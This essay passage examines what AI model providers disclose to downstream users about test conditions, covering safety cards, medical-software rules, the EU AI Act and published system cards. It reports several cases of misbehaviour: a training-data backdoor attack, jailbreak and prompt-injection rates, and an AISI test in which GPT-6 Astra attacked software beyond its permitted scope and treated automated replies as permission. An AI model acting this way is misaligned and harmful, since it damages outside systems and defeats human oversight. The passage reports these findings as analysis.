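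The same profile gives an overall accuracy range of 88% to 95%, which leaves out the 75%. The numbers are only illustrations, but a buyer who read only the range would miss the worst case. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because if one transaction in 100 is fraudulent, a module that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The profile has a place for confidence intervals but none for how the accuracy was measured or how a shop could check it.

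### The 2026 checklist for open-weight models

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a "safety card", a checklist for models with downloadable weights. They had reviewed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that safety sections often relied on broad disclaimers.

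In one part of the card, the provider ticks boxes to state assumptions about deployment, for example that recipients will fine-tune the model, that nobody controls access to it, and that nobody limits or monitors its use. These assumptions are realistic for open weights. They also make a guarantee stronger, because a claim that holds without monitoring applies to many more recipients than one that depends on the provider's monitoring.

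Another part covers behaviour under misuse, with a row each for direct harmful requests, paraphrased requests, role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, and jailbreaks. The provider fills in what it observed, such as "Refuses 95% of direct requests", and adds the size of the test, its date and whether people or a language model judged the answers. Another section covers known failures and anything the provider didn't test, with boxes for safety across languages and for use with tools. A notice near the end limits the card to one release and requires anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model to update or replace the card.

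The card covers tools, attackers and modification well. It has no field for human review of the model's answers or for settings such as temperature. It records whether the provider used filters, but not which results they apply to. The card lists conditions separately from results throughout. A clinic would find the 95% refusal rate in one section and the box for untested languages in another, and would have to work out for itself that the rate may not hold in Polish.

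Chae and colleagues deliberately put a model's origins ahead of its scores. Their card has a field for the other models that supplied training examples or feedback, because a model can pick up refusal habits and biases from them that nobody has described, while benchmark figures are optional. The list of models helps a recipient that already knows of a flaw in one of them, but a clinic can't use it to work out how often a drug will be left out. Making the figures optional seems a mistake, because recipients need measured results, and the conditions they were measured under, at least as much as they need the model's origins.

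### Models as medical software of unknown provenance

Medical device makers call existing third-party software not developed for use in a medical device "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The car industry's "safety element out of context" is close to the opposite, because its supplier designs it for reuse. The developer of a SOUP component may not know that a medical device contains it, so the device maker has to specify what it needs from the component, test it, manage its risks and watch for newly reported faults.

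*Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) proposes that device makers treat third-party machine-learning models as software of unknown provenance (SOUP), whether the device includes the model as a software library, calls it as an online service or loads it as data while running. The device maker would have to make sure that the model comes with documents on at least its input data, design and output decisions. These subjects match three risks: the training data may differ from the data in use, the design or integration may be flawed, and people may misread or misuse the output. If the developer supplies a validation data set, the device maker should use it to test whether it has integrated the model correctly.

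The proposal predates the wide use of agents and does not cover tools or unsupervised work. A bigger weakness is that the device maker has to obtain documents from a developer that has no obligation to provide them. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* raises the same problem. It observes that many open-source language models would count as SOUP, and concludes that medical providers need new documentation requirements for upstream developers. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, has asked the FDA to clarify what these developers must do, but opposes holding them to the quality rules for device makers.

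St John Lynch and colleagues argue that the usual SOUP requirements don't cover the risks of pre-trained models, and that the standards now being written for medical AI leave such models out. They also report a quiz of 44 people at a medical-device security conference in October 2025. Asked what a pre-trained model is, 34% chose SOUP and 43% chose "AI component". A third-party model can be both, so the split may not show the confusion that the authors see in it. It is more worrying that 9% (about four people) weren't sure whether they used pre-trained models in developing their products, because a firm can't check the assumptions behind a model it doesn't know it has.

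### Sharing assumptions about how a model was made

Some assumptions are about what happened before a model's release, such as whether an attacker could have tampered with it. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) points out that two products built on the same model can share these assumptions. They depend on how the producer made the model, so they are the same for everyone who uses it, but their consequences differ from product to product.

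In the paper's example of a backdoor attack, an attacker wants to get banned advertisements past an image filter. The attacker adds pictures with a faint pattern to the filter's training data, labelled as harmless, and the filter learns to pass anything that carries the pattern. The attacker must be able to both add training data and submit an advertisement with the pattern. Suppose a recipient can't rule out that outsiders added training data. The attack is possible if the recipient's product screens advertisements from anyone who buys space, but it should fail if the recipient uses the same model to sort photographs taken by its own staff, because outsiders can't submit the pattern. Both products share an assumption about the training data, but each needs its own analysis of who can supply images.

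Documenting test conditions is worthwhile because they are the same for every recipient. If a provider tested its model only in English and Spanish, it can state this once for thousands of recipients, and each recipient only has to compare the statement with its own setting.

When a producer reveals little, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues would let a recipient justify its trust by records of the model's origin, the producer's reputation, or the model's wide adoption and study. Wide adoption on its own is weak evidence of safety because most adopters may not have checked the model, much as Ariane 4's successful flights were weak evidence about the software's limits. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined how developers build shared models into their software, and found a systemic lack of checks on where the models came from or whether their files were safe. Developers left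 security to permissive default settings or bypassed the safeguards they had. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues add that a recipient should reuse an assumption only while its justification is up to date, and that confirming this takes less work than a fresh analysis.

### Whether a provider has to foresee every use

A common objection is that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. A provider in California, for example, would not know that a clinic in Kraków will use its model on discharge notes. Any list of approved uses would be incomplete at release and soon out of date.

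A provider can state the conditions it tested without predicting how the model will be used. It knows which languages, tools, settings, filters and reviewers its tests involved, because its staff chose them. The recipient already knows its own use and can compare it with those conditions. If the provider lists English and Spanish, for example, a clinic with notes in Polish can see that the provider's claim doesn't cover them. In the notation of contracts, the provider needs to describe only the set A.

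A provider can only report the differences that it thought to record, as with the short and long discharge notes. It could partly make up for this by sharing a sample of its test inputs, so that recipients can look for differences it missed. The validation data set that Stirbu and colleagues wanted for integration tests could serve this purpose too. However, published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper lists this among the problems with public benchmarks. A provider could therefore share some of its inputs and keep the rest private.

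The tested conditions may also be too narrow if recipients take them literally. No deployment matches a test in every detail, so a recipient that insisted on an exact match could never use anyone's results. The provider can help by varying one condition at a time. For instance, it might run the same notes at several temperatures and state the range over which the omission rate stayed below 1%. Recipients could then treat any temperature in that range as meeting the condition.

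A provider also can't claim that it didn't foresee uses that are already common. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that general-purpose models currently carry statements against using them for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. A provider that runs its own service can see such uses in its traffic, though a developer that only publishes weights sees much less. For uses like these, the provider should run the tests, not just report that it hasn't.

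### Exclusions that shift blame

Health disclaimers also illustrate the other main objection, that a long list of exclusions may protect the provider without informing anyone. If someone is harmed after following a model's medical advice, the provider can cite its disclaimer against doing so.

A provider with access to its traffic could estimate and publish the share of actual use that its exclusions cover. If that share is 60%, the lower bound in the probabilistic contract can't exceed 0.4, however good the model is. Publishing the share would make it hard to present an exclusion as a minor caveat when it covers most use.

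A provider that excludes medical decisions should also report how often the model helps with them anyway, because stating an exclusion in a document doesn't change what the model does. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, told two popular language models to stay within the FDA's rules on clinical advice. Across a range of scenarios, the models still readily gave the kind of decision support for which the FDA requires authorisation. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

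Chae and colleagues discuss a broader version of the objection, from legal research on mandatory disclosure. Privacy notices and nutrition labels often fail to inform people, and they can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that these failures mostly concern consumers, whereas people who build products from AI models have more technical skill. But in practice, some of the specialists in the conference quiz didn't know whether their products involved a pre-trained model, and developers in the supply-chain study skipped checks much simpler than comparing assumptions. Chae and colleagues also warn against overloading the reader, but their own card has nine sections and more than a hundred boxes and blanks.

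The five-field form makes blame-shifting harder because it takes work to fill in. Writing "not for medical use" takes no effort, but the provider has to run a test to say what happens when people ignore the exclusion. A recipient can then treat an exclusion with no evidence and no way to check it as a warning that the provider doesn't know what happens in that case.

None of this ensures that anyone reads the entries. The provider could put the conditions whose failure would do the most harm first, and number every entry as chip makers do. It could also publish the entries in a form that software can read, as Chae and colleagues suggest for their card. A recipient's software could then flag an entry when, say, someone connects a new tool.

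### What providers keep back

Providers decide what to withhold, except where the law requires them to pass information on. For security, they may withhold the exact rules of their filters, the activity that triggers an alert, and the prompts that got past the model's refusals. For commercial reasons, they may withhold the model's architecture, its training data and sometimes the exact version behind an API. Partnership on AI recommends "appropriate transparency into safeguards while protecting integrity", which leaves the provider to decide what is appropriate. Chae and colleagues go further, with fields for the most effective way to bypass a model's safety training and the least effort it takes. A recipient needs to know the effort to judge which attackers to worry about. The method is more useful to attackers, although they may well find it on their own if the weights are open.

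Providers can state most assumptions of use without revealing secrets. Suppose jailbreaks succeed 2% of the time with a provider's filters on and 20% of the time with them off. A recipient that plans to run the weights without the filters needs both figures but doesn't need to know which words the filters look for. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues likewise suggest that producers could describe their security guarantees without opening their systems to anyone.

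The recipient then has to take the figures on trust, unless someone else can examine the evidence. An independent auditor could inspect the test records under a confidentiality agreement and check whether they support the published claims. A large customer might negotiate similar access, but a small clinic almost certainly couldn't.

A model's developer could also give this information to a regulator. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper suggests a voluntary file that the developer would submit to the agency in confidence. It would cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients, its guardrails and any commitment to give notice of updates. A device maker could refer to the file in its own application, with the developer's permission. Submitting the file wouldn't get the model approved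 for any use, and the device maker would still have to show that its finished device is safe. The FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make such a file useful. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA applications, thinks developers could use this openness to attract customers.

But device makers need several of these items themselves. They can't plan for an update if the promise of notice is in a file only the FDA can read, and they can't guard against a failure they don't know about. It would be better to keep only the underlying evidence and the details of safeguards in the confidential file, and to give every recipient the conditions, the claims and the consequences of a false assumption.

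## What the law obliges providers to pass on

The European Union's AI Act also divides information about a model between regulators and recipients, but it assigns the test results to regulators. Recipients get a description of the model and have to ask for most of the information they need to compare their deployment with the provider's tests.

### The basic duty and its minimum list

The European Commission's text of Article 53, which includes the amendments of July 2026, sets two documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models. Under point (a), a provider must record how it trained and tested the model and "the results of its evaluation", and give this record on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under point (b), it must give firms that intend to build the model into an AI system enough information to have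 a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

Annex XII lists the minimum information that these firms must receive. The provider must describe the model's intended tasks and the kinds of system that can include it, and supply the acceptable use policy, release date, distribution methods and licence. The provider must also give the architecture, the number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and the type, origin and preparation of the data used for training, testing and validation.

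A provider could complete this list without giving any error rates. A software vendor building a product for the clinic with the Polish discharge notes would learn how long a note the model accepts, but not how often the model leaves out a drug or whether anyone tested it in Polish. The vendor could argue that the provider owes it more, because Annex XII is only a minimum and nobody can understand a model's limitations well without knowing where its developer tested it. The law's wording supports this argument, but the vendor would have to make it, and the provider could reply that the details are a trade secret.

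Point (b) also leaves out deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system without building one. If the clinic buys a finished summarising tool, the model's provider has to give information to the tool's maker but not to the clinic.

### Open-source models

Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if the licence lets people use, change and share the model, and the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and "information on model usage". Article 53 itself doesn't specify how much usage information is enough. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic).

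The exemption spares small developers and volunteers some paperwork, and anyone can test open weights themselves. But people who download the weights run the model without the provider's filters, so they need written conditions at least as much as API customers do.

### Instructions for high-risk systems

The Act comes much closer to requiring a statement of assumptions in its rules for high-risk systems, which include tools for recruitment and credit decisions, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Article 13 requires suppliers of these systems to give deployers instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy that the supplier measured and deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. In the language of contracts, the expected accuracy is a guarantee and the circumstances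 are its assumptions.

The instructions also cover foreseeable misuse, human oversight, hardware, maintenance and any changes the supplier planned in advance. Where appropriate, they specify the input data and give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

Article 13 requires a firm that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model to tell its customers how accurate the product is and what could reduce that accuracy. General-purpose models have no equivalent rule, and Annex XII doesn't oblige the model's provider to tell the firm either of these things about the model. The firm can and should measure its product's accuracy itself. Finding out what reduces it is harder, because the firm has to guess which circumstances to test, even though the provider may already know some of them.

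### When a recipient takes over the provider's duties

Article 25 fills part of this gap. An organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital could make a general AI office assistant high-risk by using it to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

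The original supplier must then cooperate. The July 2026 amendments specify that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing and validation. The information on failure modes is the closest these rules come to requiring an account of what happens when an assumption is false.

However, the supplier does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough. The rule gives providers a further reason to write vague disclaimers. If the hospital's staff overlooked the sentence, the hospital would have a provider's duties but no right under this paragraph to the information it needs to meet them.

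The opt-out covers suppliers of complete AI systems. A different paragraph applies to a company that supplies an AI model, tool or other component for a high-risk system. The company must agree in writing with the system's maker on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, had already treated "components" as including models, and the amended text now names models.

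This provision does not exempt suppliers that exclude high-risk use, although a supplier that doesn't want to sign an agreement can presumably refuse the customer. It exempts open-source components but not open-source general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the agreement requirement would work when thousands of strangers download a developer's model weights without signing anything.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. If these terms included a numbered list of assumptions, each with its claim and evidence, a small firm could ask for such a list without drafting the clause itself.

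### Who receives what under the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, to help providers meet their duties. Its transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) contains a Model Documentation Form that marks who each item is for. Providers should give downstream providers the items marked for them without waiting for a request. They disclose the remaining items only when the AI Office asks, either for itself or for a national authority.

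| Subject | Recipients get | Only authorities get |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names of the provider, the model and its versions; release dates; any earlier model it derives from | Evidence that a copy is authentic |
| Design | Architecture; size within a range; types and maximum sizes of input and output | Exact size; main design choices and the assumptions behind them |
| Use | Acceptable use policy; intended or prohibited uses; kinds of system that should or should not include the model | Nothing further |
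| Integration | Type of licence; ways to obtain the model; technical means; required hardware and software | A link to the licence itself |
| Data | Type, broad origin and curation methods | Subject area, region and language; quantity; how the provider obtained it; checks for bias and unsuitable sources |
| Training | Nothing | Methods and reasons for them; time, computing power and energy |

The form mentions language only as an example of what a provider might include when describing its training, testing and validation data, and only authorities receive that description. The clinic's vendor might learn that the data was text from the web, but not whether any of it was in Polish. The form mentions assumptions twice, both times in connection with how the developer designed or trained the model, and those answers also go only to authorities.

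The provider may list either the uses it intends or those it restricts, and it has the same choice for kinds of system. A provider that lists only restrictions never has to name a use it supports.

Compared with a plain statement of assumptions, the form is most complete on input formats and version names. It has no field for the users in the provider's tests, the system prompt or temperature, the tools the model had, or how long it worked unsupervised. It also has no field for which filters were on, who reviewed the outputs, or how hard testers tried to get round the model's refusals. Recipients also don't learn which claims still hold after fine-tuning or how much notice they will get before an update.

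The form also has no field for the evaluation results, even for authorities, although Article 53 includes them in the documentation that authorities can request. For models with systemic risk, the Code's safety chapter requires separate reports on how the provider assessed and reduced the risks. Those reports go to the AI Office, and the provider publishes summaries only "as necessary" (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the full text).

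Companies that sign the Code also commit to answering a recipient's request for additional information within a reasonable time, and within 14 days at most unless circumstances are exceptional. The recipient must need the information to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its product and to comply with the Act. Trade secrets remain protected.

A provider can easily turn down a vague request, so the vendor should tie each question to its product. For example, the vendor could explain that its product summarises Polish discharge notes for doctors, then ask in which languages the provider measured omissions, at what sampling temperature and with which filters on.

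Signatories also update the documentation when a new version changes the facts in it, and keep old copies for ten years after the model's release. After an accident, an investigator could use the old copies to establish what the documentation contained when a recipient relied on it.

The 14-day limit comes from the Code, not Article 53, so it covers only signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Meta was not on the list, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Companies that haven't signed the Code have the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

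The Commission could fill many of the form's gaps by amending Annex XII. Article 53 lets it do this as technology develops, through a delegated act (secondary legislation that doesn't require a new law). Adding test conditions and results to the annex would do more than improving the form, because the annex also binds companies that haven't signed the Code.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

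A recipient that fine-tunes a model may become the provider of the modified version and have to document it for others. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields explains that the guidelines assume a significant change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

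C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and a clinic fine-tunes it on 10,000 discharge notes of 1,000 tokens each. For a model of a given size, the computing power needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The clinic therefore uses less than a millionth of the computing power used in the original training, and would need about 500,000 times as much text to reach the threshold.

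The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), criticises the lack of detail about what counts as a significant change. It also notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, and accepts that the test may be difficult to apply when the original computing power is unknown. The Code's form provides both the computing power and the quantity of training data only to authorities, so a modifier has to work out whether it has reached the threshold without knowing the original computing power on which the threshold is based.

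The amount of computing power used to modify a model is also a poor guide to whether the provider's claims still hold, because even a short training run can change behaviour that the provider tested. A modifier that stays below the computing threshold doesn't become a provider under Article 53, so that article doesn't oblige it to tell the next recipient what it changed. The next recipient may get the original documents even though they no longer describe the model accurately.

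It would be better to keep the threshold and require anyone who passes on a modified model to state what they changed and which tests they repeated. Lowering the threshold might require a small firm that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand documents to produce its own copyright policy and training summary, which would not improve safety.

Modifiers above the threshold usually have to document only their own changes. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, they take on all the systemic-risk duties if the modified model has systemic risk.

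The threshold does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the provider's own later training, however extensive, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider could therefore change the model behind an API considerably, and the law would still treat it as the same model. Recipients would need updated documentation or their own tests to notice the change.

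### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period. The law firm advises providers to keep the information they give downstream firms complete, current and consistent with their other documents.

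The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while a legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better, since Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

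The briefing on Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first concerned the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations, and how providers monitor models once they are on the market. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies were asked for the summaries and for details of how they comply with copyright law. (Borak gives the figure of more than 30 for the requests as a whole.) On 11 October the Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies and that a request does not in itself establish a breach (*قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

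None of these accounts mentions questions about what providers tell recipients. The Act lets firms that build on a model raise the matter themselves by complaining to the AI Office about a provider, and the office has opened a reporting channel for them. A well-supported complaint could lead the office to demand the provider's documents. If the provider ignores a formal request or gives a misleading answer, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

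According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, a firm that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model has to rely on Article 53, the Code and whatever it can negotiate in its contract.

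### Disclosure rules in the United States

The closest American rules concern particular uses of AI, not general-purpose models. Federal certification rules for health-record software, as adopted in 2024, required software makers to let users see 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool supplied as part of their software. The attributes included the intended patients and users, the tool's role in a decision, uses to avoid, and known limitations. They also covered how relevant the training data was to the intended setting, how the tool performed on data from elsewhere, and how often the software maker would check and update it. If there was no outside validation, the software had to show that this information was unavailable.

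A hospital would learn far more from these attributes than from the minimum list in Annex XII, because it would see performance figures alongside the patients and setting they came from. But the duty applied to makers of certified software, and only for tools they supplied themselves. It did not apply to the developer of a general-purpose model on which such a tool was built. In December 2025, the federal health department proposed removing the attributes.

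Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, applied to systems that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, for example on jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. Developers had to give deployers summaries of the training data and of the system's intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations. They also had to explain how they had evaluated the system, how deployers should and should not use it, and how a person should monitor it. If a developer discovered that its system had caused or probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to warn the deployers it knew of. Annex XII does not require the information on evaluation and monitoring, or the warning.

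Colorado later postponed the start of its law from February to June 2026. Both the federal and the Colorado rules have been under revision, so the 2024 texts are not a reliable guide to what developers must do at the end of 2026. Recipients anywhere can still use those texts as a list of what to ask for in a contract.

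## What providers publish today

The AI Act lets providers withhold most of their test results from recipients, but the companies with the most capable models publish many of these results. The results appear in model cards and in system cards, which usually also describe the filters and monitoring around the model. Usage policies and developer guides give other conditions of use.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. It would describe the developer's intended uses and report results separately for different groups of people and different conditions. One of their examples was a model that detects smiles in photographs. A short card could cover its conditions because the model had one task and one kind of input. Developers kept the format for general-purpose models, which handle many tasks and many kinds of input.

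### One model with several sets of safeguards

A card may describe more than one configuration of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A recipient reading a refusal rate for harmful biology requests needs to know which configuration the rate applies to, because the extra safeguards may account for many of the refusals.

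Some safeguards apply to only one product. In an earlier card, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse in some respects at responding to people who talk about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, and planned to address it through training in later models. A firm that builds a counselling app on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it can't count on getting the fix, but it can learn from the card what it most needs to test.

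A claim about one model may also depend on tests of another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases part of its safety argument on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). Anthropic states that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. To check this argument, a recipient also has to look up how Anthropic assessed Fable 5. If Anthropic revised its judgment of Fable 5, it would have to reconsider its claim about Opus 5.

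### The system card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. For each of the ten kinds of assumption, the table shows what OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides alongside its results on harmful requests and jailbreaks, which the maker of a public chatbot would probably look at first.

| Kind of assumption | Given with these results? | Details |
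|---|---|---|
| Users and languages | In part | Separate tests for users under 18; no languages |
| Inputs | Stated | Difficult conversations based on real use; prompts from automated attackers |
| Task and errors | Stated | A response or action is an error if OpenAI's safety policies disallow it |
| Version and settings | In part | Figures for older models may come from later versions than those OpenAI launched; no system prompt or temperature |
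| Tools and unsupervised work | Can be inferred in part | Some tests involve agents and chats with connected plugins; no length of unsupervised work |
| Filters and monitoring | Stated | Off in the main tests; protections for under-18s on in the tests for that group |
| Human review | Can be inferred | The tests score what the model does, so presumably nobody reviewed it first |
| Attackers | Stated | Automated; half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of training |
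| Modification | Not given | |
| Updates and withdrawal | Not given | A change log covers the card itself, not notice of changes to the model |

OpenAI is clear about filters and attackers, two conditions that strongly affect these results. The main problem is that the card guarantees little under those conditions. OpenAI built its tests of harmful requests around cases that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The results are useful for comparing Astra with older models, but a recipient can't use them to estimate how many harmful answers its own users will receive, because that requires an error rate for a similar mix of requests.

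The figures for prompt injection come closer to a rate that a recipient could use. In OpenAI's internal tests of attacks through outside content, the model's success rate at resisting them rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell about eighteenfold. The remaining 0.21% is an average per query. If an email assistant met 100 independent attacks of the same kind, at least one would succeed about 19% of the time. The attacks also came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses in training too, so a person with a new method might do better. (OpenAI also ran tests with an outside firm, Gray Swan.)

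The card has changed several times since its release. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. A medical software firm that copied the first figures into its safety case would have had the wrong numbers for up to 19 days, or longer if nobody there checked the change log. Recipients should record the card's date with any figure they take from it.

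### Usage policies and developer guides

A recipient may need to read several documents to find all the conditions for one model. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, as seen in an unofficial copy, summarises Claude Opus 4.7 in a table that refers readers to the system card for capabilities, the usage policy for acceptable uses and the developer documentation for software integration. If Anthropic changes one of these documents, a recipient that checks only the others will miss the change.

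Usage policies are the easiest of these documents to find. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found that all 13 explain which uses they permit and prohibit. But permission is not evidence that the model works for that use. A policy may allow a clinic to summarise Polish discharge notes even if the provider never tested the model in Polish. A prohibition given without evidence wouldn't tell the clinic how well the model works either.

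Developer guides can contain assumptions in the form of advice. If a guide recommends screening incoming documents for hidden instructions, the provider may be relying on recipients to do it. Wan and colleagues gave seven of the 13 companies full marks on a group of indicators that includes recommended defences and guidance on responsible use, but gave DeepSeek no marks. To turn such advice into an assumption of use, the provider would have to state which of its results depend on recipients following it.

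### Two results that seem to conflict

According to OpenAI's system card, Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its permissions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

On 28 September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a seemingly contrary finding. Before Astra's release, AISI had used simulations to test whether the model would attack software outside the scope of a security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

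Both findings can be right because OpenAI tested the models on its own coding tasks and AISI tested them on simulated security work. Differences in skill may also explain part of AISI's result, since a weaker model might attempt an attack but fail to complete it. A company that replaces Sol with Astra could reasonably expect fewer problems in a coding tool, but should expect more in a security product until its own tests show otherwise. It could not learn this from the claim that Astra is "better aligned".

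The 29.2% figure also depends on the configuration. AISI ran the test with Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block this kind of activity, turned off. OpenAI explains that AISI had done the same in some earlier tests to measure the model's underlying capability. The figure therefore doesn't apply directly to a company that uses the released product with the filters on. If the classifiers stopped 19 of every 20 attacks, for example, the rate would be about 1.5%. A company with permission to run the model without them would have much more reason to worry about the full figure.

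Human checks were also missing. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra might attack much less often in a deployment where a person reads and refuses such requests. It still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote its instructions to limit the scope explicitly.

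According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently after it noticed signs of a simulation. The real rate could therefore be higher or lower, and a recipient can't correct for the difference.

A later AISI test had more conditions that a recipient could compare with its own setting. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run. AISI explained that the models' safeguards were off, no security staff responded to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. All three probably made the attack easier, but AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. A recipient who knows the probable effect of each condition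 can judge whether its own risk is likely to be higher or lower.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' Index gives a broader picture of disclosure, though it covers models from mid-2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens when people use it.

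Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers wrote the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent that found some details they had missed. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised their scores by about ten points on average.

The average final score was 40.69, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14. The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a deterioration. It probably reflects a harder test as well as less disclosure. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers also changed most of the 100 indicators. Of these, 55 were new, several others were made stricter, and only 9 stayed the same.

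Companies scored best on the downstream indicators, averaging 17.8 out of 36. They met 69% of the indicators on acceptable use policies but only 25% of those on usage data, and none published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Without such data, a recipient can't tell how much of a model's actual use the provider's exclusions cover.

All 13 companies published a log of changes to their models, but at least six had no published procedure for naming versions and withdrawing old ones. Customers of those six could read about a change afterwards but might not know how long the version they had tested would remain available.

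The next table shows how many of the 13 companies described a subject, measured it, and gave outsiders the means to repeat the measurement. "Safety measures" here means those a company applies to the model after its main training.

| Subject | Describes what it covers | Publishes a measurement | Lets outsiders repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety measures | 8 | 3 | 0 |

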